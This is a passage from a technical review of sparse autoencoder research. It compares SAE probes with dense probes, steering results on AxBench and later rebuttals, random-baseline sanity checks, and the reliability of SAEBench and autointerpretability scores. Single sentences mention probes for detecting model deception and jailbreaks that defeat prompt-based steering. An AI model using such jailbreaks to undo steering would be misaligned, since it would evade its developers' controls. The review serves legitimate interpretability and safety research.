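The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision.

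In this experiment, each target was a single feature represented as a direction in the activations, as SAEs assume, so neither a mismatch between human and model concepts nor a concept made of many parts can explain the gap. The SAEs still recovered the features imperfectly, which makes it more plausible that flaws in current SAEs contribute to their poor results on real models.

The two scores are not quite comparable, however. The probes learned from labels for each feature, while the latents had no labels and counted as active whenever they were above zero, so the gap partly reflects the value of labels. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which encourages them to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made them too small on purpose, because they believe that SAEs for real models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They regard the mixing as the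 problem that better SAEs should solve. The small size is realistic if they are right about real models, but nobody knows how many features a real model has.

### Which part of the verdict has survived

Someone with labelled examples of what they want to detect should begin with a dense probe, and should let it use all the tokens if the SAE probe can. This advice has held up well, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give much the same advice. Closer testing weakened the case for SAE probes, and the one clearly positive study discussed here didn't include the baseline most likely to overturn its result.

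The two main negative studies are less independent than they look. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on versions of the same model, at the same layer, with SAEs from the same collection. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether those shared choices matter. The Llama replication helps because it used a different model and different SAEs. So does a result from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cited by Smith and colleagues, that dense probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

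The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that SAEs fail to find the concepts a model uses. The artificial data show that current SAEs recover known features imperfectly, but not how poorly they recover features in a language model. Probing results also can't settle whether SAEs are good for exploring a dataset or for steering. The AxBench benchmark provided separate evidence against them for steering.

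The experiment most likely to change the practical advice would compare the full-dictionary probes that worked for Gallifant and colleagues with attention-pooled dense probes, on the same data and at several layers. If the SAE probes still performed better, the limit on the number of latents would become one of the most likely explanations for the earlier failures.

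## Whether sparse autoencoders can steer a model

The poor results of SAE probes leave open whether SAEs can steer a model, because a latent can detect a concept well and still be useless for producing it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the main negative evidence on steering. It compared twelve ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers, and SAEs scored far below prompting. Two later papers reported much higher scores for SAEs, but each changed several things at once.

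### How AxBench scores a steered answer

AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents. The website Neuronpedia publishes a short description, written by a language model, of each latent in many public SAEs. One example is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of two layers in both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

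For each concept, they drew ten everyday instructions from a set called Alpaca-Eval, and the model answered them while one of the methods pushed it towards the concept. GPT-4o mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it was related to the instruction ($i$), and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

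which counts as zero if any one rating is zero.

In one example from their own runs of the benchmark, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) amplified a "China" latent and asked the model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, and the judge rated it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. In another example, with an "Alcohol" latent, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge's ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of $3/(1/2+1/2+1)=1.5$.

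Steering too weakly leaves the concept out, and steering too hard ruins the answer, so the strength matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and steering method, chose the best on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. These are the average scores of some of the methods on the larger model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
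| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction that is used both to detect the concept and to promote it.

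The gap between SAEs and prompting is large, and the prompting score is easy to reproduce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a rerun on the same model that scored 1.079. The gap between SAEs and the difference of means is much less impressive. At layer 31, the difference of means beat the SAE on only 52 percent of concepts, counting ties as half a win. SAEs did better than directions taken from linear probes. The original paper's subtitle says that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs, but this depends on the baseline.

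### Who pays for a bad label

A wrong description puts only the SAE method at a disadvantage. The trained methods learned from examples that GPT-4o mini had written to fit the description, and prompting used the description directly, so all of them targeted the concept the judge scored. The SAE method amplified the latent that Neuronpedia listed under that description, even if the description was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions often concern single tokens and miss higher-level ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores.

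As a remedy, they also tried replacing the listed latent with the one that best separated labelled training texts with the concept from those without it. Averaged over the four layers, this raised the AUC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917. But the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157, so better labels of this kind evidently weren't enough to improve steering.

### Filtering by output score

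Arad and colleagues offered an explanation in May 2025. Some latents mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output, and selecting latents by the text that activates them favours the first kind.

To tell the two apart, they first multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for tokens. This gives a list of the 20 tokens the latent would most promote if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the opening "In my experience," and amplified the latent heavily. If the highest-ranked token from the list has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, let

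$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without it. It takes a single forward pass and no labelled examples.

One latent at layer 8 of the smaller model had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced a passable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents scored high on both.

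Other work supports the distinction between what a latent responds to and what it promotes. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 215 latents for which it had reliable descriptions of both. For 71 percent, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. They were usually related. For example, one latent responded to tourism and promoted the names of places such as Malibu. But another responded to "progress" and promoted British usages such as "whilst", which no one would expect from a description of what it responded to.

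When Arad and colleagues kept only the latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average AxBench score on the larger model was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Both are about three times the SAE scores that AxBench had reported, and the layer 31 score is higher than ReFT-r1's. But their SAEs had already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without filtering. Filtering therefore multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31, where three quarters of the total improvement over AxBench's score came before filtering.

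### Why the unfiltered scores were higher

Arad and colleagues suggested that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. Their methods differed in other ways as well:

| Choice | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Instructions | Alpaca-Eval for every concept | General, maths or coding sets, to match the concept |
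| Intervention | Add the latent's direction to the activation | Amplify the latent, then use the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation |
| Strength chosen by | The judge's overall score | Number of promoted tokens, relative to how surprising a language model found the text |
| Averaging | Harmonic mean for each answer, then the average | Average of each rating, then the harmonic mean |

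The last row looks like a detail, but it can change everything. Take an invented set of five fluent answers. Three follow the instruction and ignore the concept, and two do the reverse, with every rating either 0 or 2. By the first procedure all five answers score 0, so the average is 0. By the second, the average ratings are 0.8 for the concept, 1.2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is

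$$\frac{3}{1/0.8+1/1.2+1/2}\approx 1.16.$$

That is higher than AxBench's score for prompting, although none of the five answers did what the user wanted. Averaging before taking the harmonic mean can never lower the score, because the harmonic mean is concave. This choice therefore helped Arad and colleagues' SAEs, though nobody has measured how much.

Matching the instructions to the concept probably raised the scores too, since it is easier to mention an equation while solving a maths problem than while reviewing a concert. The rule for choosing the steering strength may have lowered them, because it wasn't designed to maximize the judge's score. Changing the judge could have raised or lowered the scores.

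None of this affects the comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAEs, which used the same procedure for both. But it does undermine the comparison with ReFT-r1 and LoRA, because Arad and colleagues copied those scores from the AxBench paper instead of rerunning the methods. The two sets of scores therefore came from different judges and were calculated differently.

A cleaner test of the filter gave a less favourable result. Liu and colleagues took one set of AxBench answers for 500 latents at layer 20 of the smaller model and plotted the average score against the share of latents kept. The area under this curve was 30.5 percent larger with their own filter, an AI agent that studies each latent, than with the output-score filter, and 23.2 percent larger than with no filter. By this measure, the output-score filter did about 6 percent worse than no filter (1.232/1.305 ≈ 0.944). The test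 covered only one layer of a small model, and the area covers every possible threshold, whereas Arad and colleagues highlighted the best of four. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of filtering by output score may not carry over from one model to another.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a different filter, based on how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Across the SAEs they trained for three models, it improved on the output-score filter by 52.5 percent on average. However, they tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so luck may have inflated the improvement if they used the same answers to choose the subset and compute the final score. Their finding that readable latents are not reliably good at steering is more secure.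 Across 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between the interpretability score and the steering score was only about 0.30.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen published what they call a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They labelled latents with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, instead of using Neuronpedia's descriptions. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share passed a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is.

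Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs for each of 11 forums. The resulting labels included "baseball" and "dinosaur". On several forums, steering the larger Gemma model with these latents scored close to AxBench's LoRA figure, though still below prompting. They had developed the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but scores also rose at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning.

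Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each latent and wrote that AxBench had used one strength for all of them. According to the AxBench paper, however, Wu and colleagues chose the strength independently for every concept and method, and multiplied it by the latent's largest recorded activation. Both studies therefore tuned the strength per latent. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for this choice. They used 20 instructions per latent instead of ten, and cross-validated by choosing the strength on 15 of them at a time.

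Their control suggests that tuning was not the cause. When they tested 100 random latents with the Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were roughly as low as AxBench's. The type of intervention is probably not the cause either. They held the latent at a fixed value, whereas AxBench's main results came from adding its direction. But Wu and colleagues had also tried fixed values and got lower scores.

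That leaves the choice of latents and the labels, and both seem to matter. Latents chosen by the new method steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so some of the gain came from the choice of latents. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. But prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions.

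This seriously weakens the comparison with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts. If simpler concepts helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too. The SAEs came close to LoRA's score on a harder list, measured at slightly different layers. The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the experiment doesn't establish this for LoRA or for the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer their second model, Llama 3.1 8B, well with the available SAEs.

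### How a rebuttal can change the question

AxBench asks how well a method steers towards a concept that somebody else has picked. A filter changes the set of concepts in the average. If it keeps a share $q$ of the latents, with an average score of $m$, and the discarded latents have an average score of $d$, then the average over all of them is

$$qm+(1-q)d.$$

At layer 20, Arad and colleagues' latents averaged 0.293 overall, and filtering does not change that average. The latents that passed the filter averaged 0.546, so if the filter kept 40 percent of all latents, the discarded ones must have averaged about 0.12, since $0.4\times0.546+0.6\times0.12\approx0.29$. The filter sorted the latents without improving any of them, so it does not help someone who wanted one of the discarded concepts.

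Sorting is still useful because a user who knows in advance that a latent won't work can look for another latent for the same concept or write a prompt. But before crediting the SAE with this advantage, analysts would have to find and score the replacement latents, or rerun the rival methods on the retained concepts alone. The retained concepts may be easier for every method, since words like "hair" are easy to slip into an answer with any of them.

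Jørgensen and Hansen changed the question further by searching SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the best-fitting pairs of latent and label, and only then testing steering. Their results show that latents with well-fitting labels exist and that many of them cause the model to write about what they detect. The results give little evidence about whether a user could steer the model toward a concept of their own choosing, because the procedure never had to find a latent for a particular request.

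AxBench has a milder version of the same weakness, which favours SAEs. It drew its concepts from lists of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that at least nominally matched it. Users could easily want to steer with a concept that has no matching latent in the dictionary.

Neither rebuttal overturns the finding that prompting is better at putting a named concept into an answer, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. But the rebuttals weaken the case against SAEs as a source of steering directions. AxBench's averages of 0.191 and 0.140 depend on both the latents and Neuronpedia's descriptions of them, and some latents are much better than those averages suggest. These papers don't test whether the best SAE directions beat LoRA or the difference of means on the same concepts.

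The AxBench team does not seem to have replied directly to either rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on supervised steering by four of the eight AxBench researchers and a new co-author, released in the same month as Arad and colleagues' paper. Wu, Yu and colleagues repeat that methods which intervene on activations or weights consistently do worse than prompting. They attribute this to the training objective and propose one that rewards the model for preferring the steered answer to the ordinary one. The new objective substantially narrowed the gap to prompting, which shows that supervised baselines had room for improvement too.

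### Fair comparisons for different uses

For someone who wants a chatbot to mention a product or adopt a theme, the relevant test compares SAEs with prompting on every concept they might need, and counts a missing or useless latent as a failure. AxBench comes close to this test, and SAEs do worse than prompting on it. Prompting is a fair baseline for this use because the user already benefits from the model's training to follow instructions, though Jørgensen and Hansen remark that this training can make the baseline seem unfair. SAEs also gain little here from not needing labelled data, because prompting needs only a description of the concept.

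Prompting is a weaker baseline when users may try to undo the steering. In the follow-up study, jailbreaks defeated prompts that told the model to avoid a concept, while the trained interventions kept working. The study did not include SAEs, so it is unknown whether they would also resist jailbreaks. A fair test would use the same jailbreaks against all the methods.

If labelled examples of good and bad behaviour are available, the fair comparison is between SAE-based steering and a difference of means computed from the same examples. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, made this comparison, using the examples to select and combine many latents. On Llama 2 7B, the ordinary difference of means changed the sentiment of the output 45 percent of the time. The version built from SAE latents did so 60 percent of the time, or 63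 percent after they added latents with similar directions, though the text became somewhat less fluent.

SAEs won most, but not all, of the comparisons across three tasks and two models. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary difference of means slightly outperformed all eight SAE variants at handling knowledge conflicts. These results are better evidence for SAE steering than a comparison with copied baselines, because the SAEs and the baselines had the same data. However, they cover three familiar behaviours rather than the hundreds of arbitrary concepts in AxBench, and the main comparison leaves out prompting.

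A researcher may instead want to know whether a latent's label is accurate. The relevant evidence is the concept rating alone, compared with the rating for other latents under the same label. Prompting is not a useful comparison here, because a good prompt reveals nothing about the latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's latents came close to prompting on the concept rating, a stronger result than their overall scores.

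*Position* (2025) generalises the objection critics had raised to SAE probing, that poor results on tasks with known concepts need not carry over to discovering unknown ones. The objection is sound, but it also means that successful steering with a known concept like baseball is no evidence that SAEs are good at discovery.

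## Whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines, and whether the scores can tell

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations or how well a language model can describe its latents. One way to test such a score is to apply it to something random, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. When researchers did this for SAEs, the random versions often scored nearly as well as the trained ones.

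### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data. To check whether an SAE had recovered a feature, they found the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).

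They also measured the variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average gives 0.

In the simpler of two datasets, all the features were equally common, and how many were recovered depended almost entirely on the kind of SAE. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies the same limit only on average across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. It still explained about 67 percent of the variance, so explaining most of the variance doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

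In the other dataset, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in real models. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the most common 8 percent of features span $0.08\times4.3=0.344$ orders of magnitude and make up about $1-10^{-0.344}\approx55$ percent of all occurrences. An SAE that recovered only those features would have found 8 percent of the dictionary but more than half of the features present in a typical activation. Which figure matters depends on the use. The 8 percent matters more to someone searching for a rare and dangerous concept,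 which would be among the 92 percent of features the SAE missed.

### Three partly random SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with three baselines. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The baselines restrict different parts:

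- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that fix what each latent responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, everything trains, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If a score reflects what an SAE has learned, restricting the learning this much should lower the score a lot. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

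| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The causal editing test transfers latent values from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The test's score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. Korznikov and colleagues also computed an autointerpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. On this score, the soft-frozen SAE got 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

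Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 for the baseline, 0.72 for the SAE) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder baseline and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither did as well on the other test. Picking the best of three baselines for each score favours the baselines, just as picking the best of 20 SAE probes favoured SAEs in the invented example. Across all the models, layers and baselines, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

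Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder kept 87 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing ($0.192/0.221$) and the frozen encoder kept 62 percent. On causal editing, an edit that changes nothing also scores about 0.5, because it passes one half of the test and fails the other. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The near-ties on Llama therefore mean that hardly any of the SAEs, trained or not, could edit the model.

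The details of the freezing matter even more for the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction $d$ whose similarity with its starting point $w$ is exactly 0.8 can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $w$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so training can point $u$ at the feature and reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it. A typical random direction has a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to align fully with a given feature is below one in $10^{315}$. That rules out perfect learning, but partial learning remains easy.

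Their own variations suggest that partial learning matters. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, which they take as evidence that the score is insensitive to learning. But fixing the directions completely lowered it to 0.562. This last small restriction reduced the score about three times as much as all the earlier ones combined, so most of the benefit of learning seems to come from the small adjustments that the soft-frozen SAE can still make.

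The frozen decoder has a different problem, because probing and autointerpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. A test described below confirms this, since shuffling a trained decoder left both scores unchanged. The frozen decoder's encoder trains normally, so its good probing score doesn't show that a random SAE does well. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for these two scores, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on autointerpretability.

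### Random language models and the dead salmon

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the input for a word was different each time it appeared.

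They trained ordinary SAEs on all of these and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing. In this method, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the right tokens are marked in other texts. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that autointerpretability scores separated trained single-layer models from random ones, so whether the scores separate the two depends partly on model size.

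The overlap probably occurs because a random network still carries information about its input. Every occurrence of "cat" enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can devote a latent to it, and "active on the word cat" is an easy description to write and to check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random models. The SAEs had therefore found different things in trained and random models, but the autointerpretability score did not reflect the difference.

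The paper's original title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", could be read as a criticism of SAEs. The revised title criticizes the metrics instead, and Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) relates such findings to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

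The paper gives an example with BERT, an older language model, whose weights the researchers had randomised. Many of the model's internal measurements correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but the probe is harder to dismiss because even a random network preserves some information about which words it received, and those words do predict the sentiment.

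The paper therefore recommends comparing results with those from a random network as well as with chance. Other comparisons answer different questions. For example, comparing with a partly trained model can show when a result appears during training. These comparisons don't solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well. Even if an SAE beat every random control, many other dictionaries could have done the same.

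The analogy to the dead salmon is limited because a dead salmon has no thoughts about photographs, whereas a random network does transform its input. A latent for "cat" may correctly describe part of that transformation, so finding one is a false discovery only if someone presents it as something the network learned.

### Two readings of a tie

When a trained SAE and a random baseline get the same score, the SAE may have learned nothing useful, or the score may be unable to detect what it learned. The tie is equally likely in either case, so telling them apart requires a second measurement that would give different results in the two cases.

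The spread over tokens is such a measurement for Heap and colleagues' experiment, and it favours the second reading. The synthetic data favour the first reading for three of the four kinds of SAE, which had missed most of the features. The variance explained did not reveal the problem there either, since all four SAEs scored the same on it even though one had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

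Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that scores were similarly insensitive to the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were close to those of the references, and autointerpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the latents strictly matched a latent in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, compared with 29 percent after 50 million.

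The 29 percent may be a better result than it seems, because Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30 percent of their latents, though they studied a different model. But 2 percent is far below that level, so very different dictionaries can get nearly equal scores.

The scores can partly distinguish trained SAEs from damaged ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) made two damaged versions of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent kept its activity but received another latent's direction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random ones and kept the number of active latents about the same.

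| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, standard datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on the 113-dataset suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Every score separated the trained SAE from the fully random one. This weakens the impression that random SAEs do as well as trained ones, because Korznikov and colleagues' closest matches came from random SAEs that could still learn a great deal in training. But the first three scores didn't change when the decoder became meaningless, so they can't support a claim about the directions an SAE has found. A random SAE that scores 0.74 could also easily be mistaken for a mediocre trained one if nobody ran the comparison.

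### The SAEBench audit

These damaged SAEs were part of a larger audit in which Chanin examined six scores from SAEBench, a widely used suite of SAE tests that he had helped develop.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The test switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the $N$ latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes.

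Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any variation in its score was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that one should take seriously, when each has been scored once, is

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt{2}\approx2.776\times1.414\,s\approx3.93\,s.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor 2.776 is the 95 percent cutoff from a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. For SCR with $N=500$, $s$ was 0.022, so the minimum reliable difference is $3.93\times0.022\approx0.086$.

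| Score | Average | $s$ | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on the 113-dataset suite, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing with one latent, standard datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerpretability, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with $N=50$, the difference must be almost as large as the score. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for other SAEs, because $s$ varied by up to about a factor of two among the four he tested.

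Chanin's formula also applies to the random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues' probing gap of 0.029 is the difference between two averages of three runs, so the minimum reliable difference is $t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt{2/3}\approx2.27\,s$. (Chanin gives the multiplier as roughly 1.6, which is the result of using 1.96 instead of 2.776.) The scores had standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder, or about 0.021 pooled, which makes the minimum reliable difference about 0.047. The experiment could not have reliably detected a gap of 0.029, so it is more accurate to call the comparison inconclusive than a match.

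Chanin then tested the scores against known features. He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark he had built with Garriga-Alonso, ranked them by how closely their directions matched the true features, and compared this ranking with the one from each score. For the tasks that an SAE of this size should handle, probing had rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 with the true ranking. TPP's correlation was about zero with $N=10$, the usual setting. SCR's was 0.65 with $N=10$ but −0.64 with $N=500$, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with $N=10$, SCR ranked an artificial SAE given the exact true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

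Chanin also recorded the scores of four SAEs as they trained on real activations. With $N=500$, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so someone choosing by these scores would prefer a less trained SAE. With $N=10$, SCR also fell for two of the four.

A score may fall because training really does spread a concept over more latents, making it harder to remove. That explanation is unconvincing for SCR, because its scores at $N=500$ also contradicted the known ground truth in the synthetic experiments. Chanin advises against using either test.

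The remaining scores can distinguish very different SAEs but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one kind of SAE, with three seeds each. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from chance on only seven of 34 measurements, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant won with each seed. A team that compared these variants once could have published any of several conclusions about which was best.

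### How autointerpretability scores vary

An autointerpretability score depends on several choices unrelated to the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them: the text collection, the random sample of activating examples, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. They tested SAEs on two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, with four scoring methods. Simulation predicts how active a latent will be on each token, detection predicts which texts will activate it, fuzzing evaluates marked tokens, and purity measures whether the latent's strongest activity is limited to the described concept.

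They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score when the procedure changes. If the first is 0.03 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. On Pythia 160M they found:

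| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

(An estimate can fall slightly below zero when there is no agreement.) Changing only the sample made most rankings of latents nearly worthless. With every method except fuzzing, the ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

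Van der Ben and colleagues then compared the effects of these four choices with the effect of SAE architecture, using three architectures. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did, for every scoring method and both language models. For simulation on Pythia, the sample alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and architecture for less than 7 percent. Architecture's largest share was 11 percent, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50 percent.

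Some of the variation between collections is legitimate, since a latent for programming code may make sense on GitHub and not on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two general collections of web text, which is harder to justify.

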